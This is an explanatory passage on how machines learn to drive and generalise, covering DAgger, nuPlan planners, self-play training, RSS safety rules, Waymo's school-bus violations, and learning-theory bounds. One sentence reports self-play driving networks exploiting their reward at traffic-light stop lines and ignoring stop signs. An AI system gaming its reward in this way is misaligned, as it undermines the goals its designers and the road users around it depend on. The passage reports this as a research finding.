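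Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain hardly any examples from which a machine could learn to steer back after drifting towards the verge. Pomerleau dealt with this by shifting and rotating the camera images to show the road as it would look from a car that was out of position, then calculating the steering that would bring the car back. This works for keeping to a lane, where the right steering can be calculated from geometry, but no such calculation gives the right response to another driver who changes his mind halfway through a junction.

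### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a learned driver makes ten decisions a second and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45 per cent. Most such slips would be harmless to a human driver, who would correct the steering a moment later. A system that copies human drivers may not do so, because the slip can take it into a situation that no driver recorded. There it has no examples to go by, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away.

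In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the human driver met, and let *T* be the number of decisions in the drive. Every moment spent driving badly costs at most one point. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first slip, so a slip at the first decision spoils all *T* steps, a slip at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is then at most about

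ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε*T*² / 2

Ross and Bagnell's general bound also grows with the square of the drive's length, as the learner's total loss exceeds the driver's by at most ε*T². With ε at 0.001, the sum above comes to 180 bad steps, or 18 seconds, in the one-minute drive and 720 steps, or 72 seconds, in a two-minute drive. Doubling the length of the drive therefore quadruples the possible loss. If the learner recovered from every slip at once, the figures would be only 0.6 and 1.2 steps.

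This bound describes the worst case, and a learner that can recover from its mistakes does much better. But nothing in the recordings guarantees that a system trained only to copy them will learn to recover, and a low error rate on recorded drives doesn't show whether it has.

The obvious remedy is to collect examples of the situations that the learner gets itself into. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a way of doing this in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

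1. Train a first version on recordings of the human driver.
2. Let that version drive, in a simulator or with a person ready to take over, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the human expert what he would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the earlier examples, train again on everything, and repeat.

If the learner tends to drift to the right, the second round contains many examples of a car too far to the right, each with the correction an expert would make. The bound then becomes roughly

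*u* × ε × *T*

where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate on the situations the learner itself meets. If *u* is five steps, the one-minute drive loses at most about 5 × 0.001 × 600 = 3 steps, and a two-minute drive loses six.

The better bound depends on several assumptions. The expert must be available to label the new situations, though people find it awkward to say how far they would have turned the wheel of a car they were not driving. There must also be enough rounds of training. Some program in the search space must match the expert closely across all the collected situations, or ε will not be small. Finally, *u* must not grow with the length of the drive. If one wrong action can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the journey, *u* is about as large as *T*, and the bound grows with the square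 of *T* again.

Researchers still build on DAgger. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a procedure based on it, in which many simulated cars learn together using images of the road. The paper contrasts this with plain copying, which relies on a fixed and narrow set of human demonstrations.

### When old rules beat new learners

A 2023 contest compared written rules with learning, giving both the same inputs. It used nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The entries were planners, programs that choose a car's path once the positions of the road and everything on it are known. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the planner that came first among 25 teams.

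It builds on a written rule from 2000 called the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which sets a car's acceleration:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ − (*s*\* / *s*)²)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it aims for, *s* the distance to the vehicle in front and *s*\* a safety margin. People choose the maximum acceleration *a* and the exponent δ, which is usually 4. If *a* is 1 and the margin is 20 metres, a car doing 10 metres per second and aiming for 15 accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared when the vehicle in front is 40 metres away. At 20 metres it slows slightly, and at 10 metres it brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared.

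Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed suited every scene. A high one made the car aggressive and a low one held it up. Their planner, PDM-Closed, therefore tries several:

1. It finds the line along the middle of the lanes on its route.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It uses IDM to generate 15 possible paths, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
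4. It simulates four seconds of each path and scores it for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.
5. It takes the path with the highest score, but brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The table gives results on 1,118 test scenes. The driving score measures how well the planner drives when it controls the car and the other cars react. The prediction score measures how closely the planner's proposed path matches the human driver's. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

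| Planner | Method | Driving | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 86 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, with learned changes after two seconds | 92 | 84 |

Among the planners that used only rules or only learning, the three that best predicted the human driver's path drove worst. PDM-Open, a small network trained on about 177,000 examples, shows why. In one scene it started along the lane the human had chosen, but within half a second its small errors were compounding, and it eventually left the road. The rule-based planner IDM chose a different lane from the human, so it scored badly on prediction, but it stayed on the road.

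The contest scored prediction as well as driving, so the winning entry combined PDM-Closed with a learned component. But the learned component had no effect on how the car drove, because it changed only the part of the planned path after the first two seconds, and the simulator acts only on those two seconds. When Dauner and colleagues let the learned component adjust the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan team's account, also concludes that learned planners needed further processing of their output to drive well.

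The contest was easier for rule-based planners than a real street would be. The simulator gave every planner exact positions and an accurate map, so the rules did not have to cover seeing, which is the hardest part to write. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its scoring formula closely resembles the contest's. The cars around it followed IDM, which made them predictable and unrealistically passive. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had driven real cars with learned planners, while doing so with rules remained a significant challenge.

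### Learning by practice instead of copying

A program can learn to drive without copying human drivers. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network this way in a simulator called Gigaflow. The same network controls every simulated car, bicycle and pedestrian, an arrangement known as self-play. It has about six million parameters and was trained without recordings of human driving.

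No one wrote instructions for merging either. In one test, simulated cars in several lanes had to merge into one to get past an obstruction. After about 3 million kilometres of practice, cars in the far lane sometimes managed it, and after 90 million kilometres, all of them did so reliably. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At under $5 per million kilometres, it cost less than $8,000.

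People did write the reward, which rose when a vehicle reached its goal and fell when it collided, left the road, braked harshly or crossed a stop line illegally. The size of most penalties varied at random from one vehicle to another, and the penalty for a stop-line violation could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A vehicle with a penalty near zero had almost no reason to stop at red lights, so the others had to learn to cope with such drivers. For testing, the researchers could set the same network to drive cautiously.

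Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the network beat the best earlier planner on nuPlan and two other tests, without training on any of them. The rule-based planner had already scored 92 out of 100 on the nuPlan scenes, which left at most eight points to gain. The new network collided in 15 of the 1,118 scenes. The researchers attributed nine of the collisions to sensor noise or faulty starting positions, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In a larger test drawn from Waymo's recordings, the network collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and they judged that it could have avoided five of those collisions. The researchers assessed fault themselves, but they published videos of the collisions.

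Different tests can reward different driving. CARLA, one of the three simulators, penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another car. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations but does reward progress, so running a red light can raise the score.

When Gigaflow's network drove among cautious copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but all the drivers around it had learned the same habits. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training their own network in self-play and then changing the traffic. Their network hardly ever caused a collision among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed IDM, and longer training did not close the gap. They used at most a tenth as many steps of experience as Gigaflow, and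 they credit Gigaflow's random penalties with making its network sturdier.

They also built a hybrid that uses PDM-Closed when at least one of the 15 rule-based paths is acceptable. If every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the learned network takes over. The planner then simulates the network's highest-ranked actions for one second and scores them before choosing. The table compares the hybrid with its two parts and with systems trained to imitate people. The first two columns use 1,000 scenes each, with a mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. interPlan is a harder version of nuPlan.

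| Planner | Ordinary scenes | Crowded, interactive scenes | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 61.1 | 24.6 | 92.1 | 41.7 |
| Self-play | 59.9 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| SMART (imitation) | 45.6 | 29.5 | – | – |
| DiffusionPlanner (imitation) | – | – | 82.8 | 25.8 |
| Hybrid | 68.5 | 56.7 | 92.5 | 43.2 |

The rules are slightly better than self-play in ordinary traffic and much worse where the car has to negotiate. This suggests that the 2023 result reflected how easy most nuPlan scenes were more than the merits of rules in general. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following a lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve those scenes. But self-play scored 39 for comfort on nuPlan, compared with 95 for the rules, because its reward did not include comfort. Sadigh's point about incomplete lists therefore applies to rewards as well as to rules.

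Their crowded scenes had no working traffic lights or stop signs, so they could not show whether a learned driver obeys either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a self-play driver that its developers hoped to run in Tartu, Estonia. It used many of Gigaflow's ideas but fell short of Gigaflow's results. Through practice, its networks learned to merge and to negotiate junctions without collisions, but they disregarded stop signs, even though a rule for stopping at one takes a single line to write. They also found ways to exploit the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

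A self-play driver may also drive well by its own standards but puzzle the people around it. *SPACeR* (2025) describes one remedy, adding a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving. Gigaflow has run only in simulation, where the simulator supplies positions instead of cameras. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that both problems must be solved before anyone can claim that the method works on real roads.

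### Safety rules that check a learned driver

Another way to combine the methods is to let a learned system propose actions and have written rules reject any that are unsafe. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed a set of such rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules cover the distance to the car in front and to cars alongside, right of way, and places where something may be hidden from view.

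The rule for following another car shows how it works. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it possibly can. The car behind needs a moment to respond, during which it might even be speeding up, and then brakes at a moderate rate. The safe distance is whatever lets it stop in time:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*f² / (2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate in that time, *b* is its braking rate after that, and *B* is the front car's maximum braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

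If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Given these numbers, the result follows from mechanics, as Stark and Bowyer's stability test for chairs did, so it holds however the car's driving system was trained.

But the numbers have to be right. If the front car is doing 15 metres per second and the sensors report 20, the true safe distance is about 51 metres, and the rule approves a gap that is 11 metres too short. If the sensors miss the car, the rule never applies. If they report a drifting plastic bag as a solid object, the car keeps its distance from the bag unnecessarily. Somebody also has to choose *B*. A cautious value makes the car leave gaps that other drivers will fill, and a less cautious one doesn't cover the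 hardest braking. The proof shows that a car that obeys the rules will not cause a collision if its perception is correct and the assumed limits hold, but it doesn't show that either condition is true.

### The cars that passed school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. The rule is easy to state, but Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it.

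In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation after reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six by schools in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

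Waymo's cars could slow or stop for a bus and then pass it while the bus's signals were on. Waymo updated its software to fix this defect and told the regulator that every affected car had the new version by 17 November 2025. In December it issued a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. A software recall is a formal record of a defect and its remedy, and nobody has to bring a car in.

The update did not end the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine. Bus cameras recorded the Austin cases, and a district spokesman said the violations had continued after the recall. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children travel to and from school. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that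 the company met the Austin district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo said that its update had "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour around buses.

On 23 January, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, opened its own inquiry. Its preliminary findings on one case, from the morning of 12 January, show where the rule failed. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes what happened:

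1. A bus in Austin stopped with its red lights flashing and both its stop arms out. The weather was clear.
2. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. The assistant answered "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

The question contains almost exactly the condition in the rule, so the software evidently had some form of that rule. But it had no reliable way to determine whether the condition was true, and it sent the question to a person, who answered it wrongly. No rewording of "stop for a school bus with active signals" would have helped. DAgger depends on a person in a similar way, since its corrections are useful only if the expert's answers are right.

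Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus that morning. Drivers who ignore the rule would be bad examples for a system that copies what most people do. This is one reason to write such a rule down rather than rely on imitation, as long as the program has some way to detect when the rule applies.

The 12 January case doesn't explain all the others. In principle, a car could miss a faint stop arm, lose track of a flashing light between flashes, or decide too early that the bus had finished loading. According to the recall, cars with the defect first slowed or stopped, which suggests that many of them had at least detected something that called for caution.

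On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. The agency will now assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA's finding and Waymo's statement could both be true, because most of the violations may have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, and later changes may have worked where the first update did not. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations stopped.

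Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. At 2,000 encounters a week, a system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would still break the rule about twice a week. The company is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but neither Blad nor Lung and Carlson report figures that would let anyone check this.

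Conditions that are rare on any one street have caused other trouble. During a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because the signals had gone dark. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and said that similar incidents had happened in May. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped selling freeway rides in every city but continued tests with specialists at the wheel. Kelety reports that the ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

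### Comparing crashes with human drivers

None of this shows whether such cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also pass school buses and drive into roadworks. Comparing them requires crash rates for both, and the human rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash and where people were driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that people across the United States drive about 829,000 kilometres for each crash reported to the police. That is 33 times the distance per crash in some narrower settings such as San Francisco, where they say it can be as low as 24,800 kilometres.

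A driverless fleet that crashed once every 200,000 kilometres would look four times worse than the first figure and eight times better than the second. A fair comparison would use the same streets, hours and definition of a crash for the fleet and human drivers. Companies generally have sensor records of even light bumps, which many human drivers never report, so counting every contact puts the driverless fleet at a disadvantage. Waymo has stopped carrying passengers on freeways, so its paid rides should no longer be compared with a human crash rate that includes freeway driving. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so comparing death rates requires data from far more driving.

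Companies also compare their cars with human drivers in individual accidents. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so on these figures the Waymo car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 miles per hour.

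The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been driving at 17 miles per hour. But other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time and whether it kept to posted speed limits.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. For example, Lung and Carlson report that none of the school-bus incidents known by January 2026 involved a collision.

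## How much a few hundred examples can establish

Gigaflow's cars could practise for 1.6 billion kilometres because their driving was simulated. A workshop that wants a program to sort its furniture may have only 300 labelled objects. Suppose it describes each object with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a back, whether it has arms and whether its main surface is at knee height. Each added feature doubles the number of possible descriptions, so 20 features allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Even if the 300 objects all have different descriptions, they cover only 0.03 per cent of the possibilities. A learner that has no prior knowledge must work out labels for the other 1,048,276 descriptions without examples of them.

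### What the examples leave open

In a smaller case, three yes-or-no features give eight possible descriptions. If the examples include six of them, the remaining two could be both chairs, both tables, or one of each in either order. All four possibilities agree with the examples. Whatever a learner answers for these two, it gets both right in one possibility, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four possibilities, it gets one of the two right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

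The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this count. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on inputs they have not seen, even one that deliberately gives the opposite of the sensible answer. With two labels, that average is 50 per cent.

To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit its examples equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to Mitchell, who proved in 1980 that a learner without any bias cannot outperform memorisation. Such a learner could keep every rule consistent with its 300 examples and let them vote on a new description. The vote would always be a tie, because for each rule that answers "chair" there is another that differs from it only on that description.

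The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because nearly all the labellings in its average look like the results of coin tosses. If real labels worked like that, painting a chair would have an even chance of changing its label to "table". In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) point out that the proofs need very strong assumptions of this kind. They argue that real problems share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it.

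David Wolpert, who proved several of the theorems, gives a formula for a learner's performance in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). In the formula, performance depends on how well the learner's way of choosing rules matches the probabilities of the possible right answers. He argues that scientists who check hypotheses against data they have held back also rely on an assumption about which hypotheses are likely to be true.

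Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, agree that anything that learns from data alone must have a bias, but they deny that all learning methods are therefore equally unjustified. In their view, many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that someone chose for the task. The bias is in the model, and the person who chose the model can defend that bias using what they know about furniture. They can then use learning theory to work out how well the method will do if the model contains a good rule.

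### A guarantee for a list of rules

One of the simplest guarantees of this kind starts with a list of *H* candidate rules that somebody fixes before looking at the examples. If the learner picks a rule from the list that fits all *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − *d* its true error is at most

(ln *H* + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*

The proof is short:

1. Take one bad rule, with a true error above ε. It gets each example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*).
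2. The list contains at most *H* bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is less than *H* × e^(−ε*m*).
3. Setting this chance equal to *d* and solving for ε gives the formula.

For the furniture, the list could contain every rule of the form "it is a chair if it has all of these features". There is one such rule for each possible set of required features, so *H* is 2²⁰. With 300 examples and *d* = 0.05, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00) / 300, or about 5.6 per cent. If one of these rules fits all 300 objects, it will be wrong about at most 5.6 per cent of new ones, unless the examples were an unlucky draw, which happens less than one time in 20.

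This works because each example now affects many answers. A single chair without arms eliminates the half of the rules that require arms, leaving only rules that ignore them. When every labelling was allowed, one example also eliminated half the rules, but the rest still gave conflicting answers for every other description.

Wittgenstein would have doubted that any list of required features fits chairs. The candidate rules can also include ones that require "at least *k* of these features", with *k* anywhere from 1 to 20. This raises the number of rules, *H*, from one million to about 21 million, but the bound rises only to 6.6 per cent. The bound depends on the logarithm of *H*, so each doubling of the number of rules adds less than a quarter of a percentage point. Using twice as many examples would halve the bound.

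The guarantee requires independent examples from the same distribution as the objects the program will meet later. It also becomes useless when the list is too long. If the list contains every possible labelling of the 1,048,576 descriptions, the formula gives an upper bound of 2,423 on the error rate, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 300 examples, its bound is about 74,000, and a million examples would only reduce it to 22, which is still above 1.

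### Networks that could have memorised everything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several such networks twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The results below are for training without any of the usual measures against overfitting, which is a close fit to the training examples that does not carry over to new ones.

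| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

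The networks fitted random training labels almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new photographs because there was nothing to learn from such labels. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. The networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. A larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories.

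So the networks could have memorised the true labels in the same way, but what they learned from those labels worked on new photographs. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are two standard measures of how well a set of rules can fit arbitrary labels, and the theories based on them guarantee generalisation only when the fit is poor. These networks fit arbitrary labels very well, so neither theory can explain why they generalise. The usual techniques against overfitting don't explain it either, because the small Inception's test accuracy was already 85.8 per cent without them and rose only to 89.1 per cent with them.

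The table also gives good evidence of inductive bias. All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly and had similar numbers of parameters, but the small Inception was about 35 percentage points more accurate on new photographs than the fully connected ones. The fully connected networks have a separate weight for every pixel in every unit of the first layer. Inception applies the same small patterns of weights all over the image, which builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it is.

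*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that theory has been able to explain such results for decades. We can let a learner choose any rule but give it a preference for simple ones, instead of limiting which rules it may choose. Wilson's example is a curve built from many powers of *x*, with larger penalties on higher powers. The learner fits a nearly straight line where it can and adds bends only where the data require them. It can fit pure noise, as the networks did, but it still fits orderly data with a simpler curve.

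The matching guarantee gives each rule a weight *P* before anyone sees the examples, with all the weights adding up to at most 1:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*m*)

The list of rules can now be infinite, and the chosen rule does not have to fit every example. The weights can be set by length, so that a rule that takes *C* bits to write down gets a weight of about 2^(−*C*), with a small correction. For a network, the size of its compressed file then matters instead of the number of its parameters. Wilson cites a result of this kind for a network with millions of parameters. With at least 95 per cent probability, the network's error on CIFAR-10 is no more than 16.6 per cent.

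This bound can distinguish learning from memorising. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and if each is given one of ten labels at random, recording the labels takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all these random labels cannot usually be compressed below that size, and at that size the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing about new photographs.

With 300 examples, the formula's bound falls to 25 per cent only if a rule that makes no mistakes on them fits into about 39 bits. A computer needs about that much space for five letters of ordinary text. Three hundred examples can therefore support a firm guarantee only if the right rule is very short in the terms the learner starts with. The specialists who chose what to record about each soybean plant supplied such terms, and earlier training on other data can also supply them. A rule without a guarantee may still work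 well, but only a test can show whether it does.

Wilson's account leaves open why training finds compressible networks. He suggests that, of the parameter settings that fit the data in a large network, those that generalise well vastly outnumber those that generalise badly. The settings that generalise well tend to be "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, so the parameters can be stored less precisely and take up less space. He cites researchers who drew parameters at random until the loss was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones, so gradient descent may not be the main source of the bias towards such solutions. Zhang and colleagues had looked to gradient descent for an explanation because it favours small weights in simpler models. However, it is easy to construct flat solutions that do not generalise better, and Wilson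 says it is an open question why larger models are more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) still describes generalisation as a central puzzle. It reports that networks that had memorised the same random labels gave substantially different answers on new images, so fitting the same examples perfectly did not determine how they would classify new ones.

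### How error falls with more examples

The guarantees above give upper limits. To find out how quickly a particular learner improves, people train it on larger and larger sets and plot its error on new cases. The result is called a learning curve. It often follows a power law:

error = *A* × *m*^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many examples halve the error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A furniture sorter that is wrong 20 per cent of the time after 300 examples would need 3,000 to reach 10 per cent and 30,000 to reach 5 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent means dividing the error by 20, which takes 20^(1/0.3), or about 22,000, times as many examples, for a total of about 6.5 million.

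*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) reports power laws in every field tested. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), measured exponents for deep networks range from 0.07 to 0.35 and depend mostly on the field. For simpler models with a fixed number of parameters, *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives typical exponents of 0.5 or 1. The two guarantees earlier in this section shrink at these rates.

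| Exponent *b* | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to go from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 85% | 20,000 times | 4 billion billion times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times | 22,000 times |
| 0.35 | 45% | 7 times | 5,200 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times | 400 times |
| 1 | 10% | 2 times | 20 times |

Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lower the whole curve but do not make it steeper. With an exponent of 0.3, a design that halves the error at every dataset size helps as much as collecting ten times the data, and it may cost somebody with 300 examples much less.

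The pattern fails at both ends. With very few examples, networks do little better than the best available guess, and error barely falls until they have enough data for the power law to begin. If three hundred examples fall in this flat part of the curve, as they may, the early results would not show how far additional data would reduce error. At the other end, error may level off above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes such a floor in the curve, which it treats as a local description of experiments rather than a universal law. If the sorter's floor is 4 per cent, perhaps because labellers disagree about whether beanbags are chairs, only the other 16 points shrink. Error would be 12 per cent at 3,000 examples and 8 per cent at 30,000, and no amount of data would bring it to 1 per cent.

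*The Shape of Learning Curves* gives reasons for caution even about the middle of the learning curve. Researchers often judged the fit by eye, without statistical tests or comparisons with other curves, and they had to tune the network separately for each number of examples to get a clean line.

### Kinds seen only once

Learning curves flatten partly because new examples increasingly repeat old ones. Suppose somebody sorts the 300 objects into kinds, such as dining chair, beanbag and barber's chair, and finds that 60 of the objects are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next object is of a new kind at 60/300, or 20 per cent:

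chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of examples

Of the 300 objects in the collection, 60 are each the only one of their kind. Any of the 300 could equally have arrived last, so the last object had a 20 per cent chance of being a new kind when it arrived. The next object should have about the same chance.

The estimate needs no assumption about how many kinds exist, but it doesn't identify the missing kinds or show whether the program will get them wrong. The program may easily recognise a new kind of dining chair with an unusual back, for example. The estimate also depends on how finely we divide the kinds, since every object is unique if we look closely enough.

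Rare kinds alone can make error fall as a power law. Suppose a learner knows only the kinds it has met, and the frequency of the *k*th most common kind is proportional to 1/*k*². After *m* examples, it has met most of the kinds up to about number √*m*. The rarer ones still make up roughly 1/√*m* of what it will meet next, so its error falls with an exponent of 0.5. If the frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/*k*^1.43, the exponent is only 0.3. Hutter's toy model can also produce a power law with any exponent.

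Data of this kind have a long tail, meaning that many rare cases together make up a substantial share of the data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman used long tails to explain why good learners might need to memorise. By his definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the full set but would be unlikely to do so if that example were left out of training.

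An odd example may be a labelling mistake or the first of a rare kind, and a learner has no way to distinguish the two. Suppose half of the 60 single objects are mistakes or one-offs, and each of the other 30 belongs to a real kind that makes up one object in 600. Together these 30 kinds make up 5 per cent of future objects. A learner that ignores all single examples and guesses on these kinds gets half of them wrong, which adds 2.5 percentage points to its error. Memorising the mistakes and one-offs does little harm because few future objects will resemble them, so the learner does best by memorising all 60.

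The spam filter that stored whole messages had no such benefit because it recognised only exact copies, whereas Feldman's learner must also apply a memorised label to similar objects. Rules for rare cases can help or harm. AQ15's rarest lists of conditions helped to locate tumours but made its predictions about breast cancer worse.

Later work supports the idea but limits it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes that a learner is likely to memorise every example in the tail, but that only some of them help it with any test case. Measuring how strongly the learner memorised an example does not distinguish useful examples from mislabelled ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising is harmful when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data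 Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, argues that a memorised rare case can also help with other kinds of cases, because a model can combine it with others.

### What a test without errors shows

A test avoids many of these problems, because the tester doesn't need to know how a program works or how many rules its training could have chosen from. A program with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 300 trials without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, but we can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

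The guarantee for a list of rules gives the same figure if the list contains only one rule. Then ln *H* is zero, and the bound is ln(20)/300, or 1.0 per cent. The earlier bound of 5.6 per cent is higher because it allows for choosing among a million rules with the same examples used to test the choice. Testers who try 100 programs on one test set and report one that made no mistakes need a smaller allowance of the same kind, which raises the limit for that program to about 2.5 per cent.

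Someone with only 300 labelled objects cannot use all of them for both training and testing. Keeping back 100 for testing leaves 200 for training, and a perfect score on the 100 shows only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. In a test on 300 objects, a perfect score would lower that limit to 1.0 per cent, but one mistake would raise it to about 1.6 per cent and two to about 2.1.

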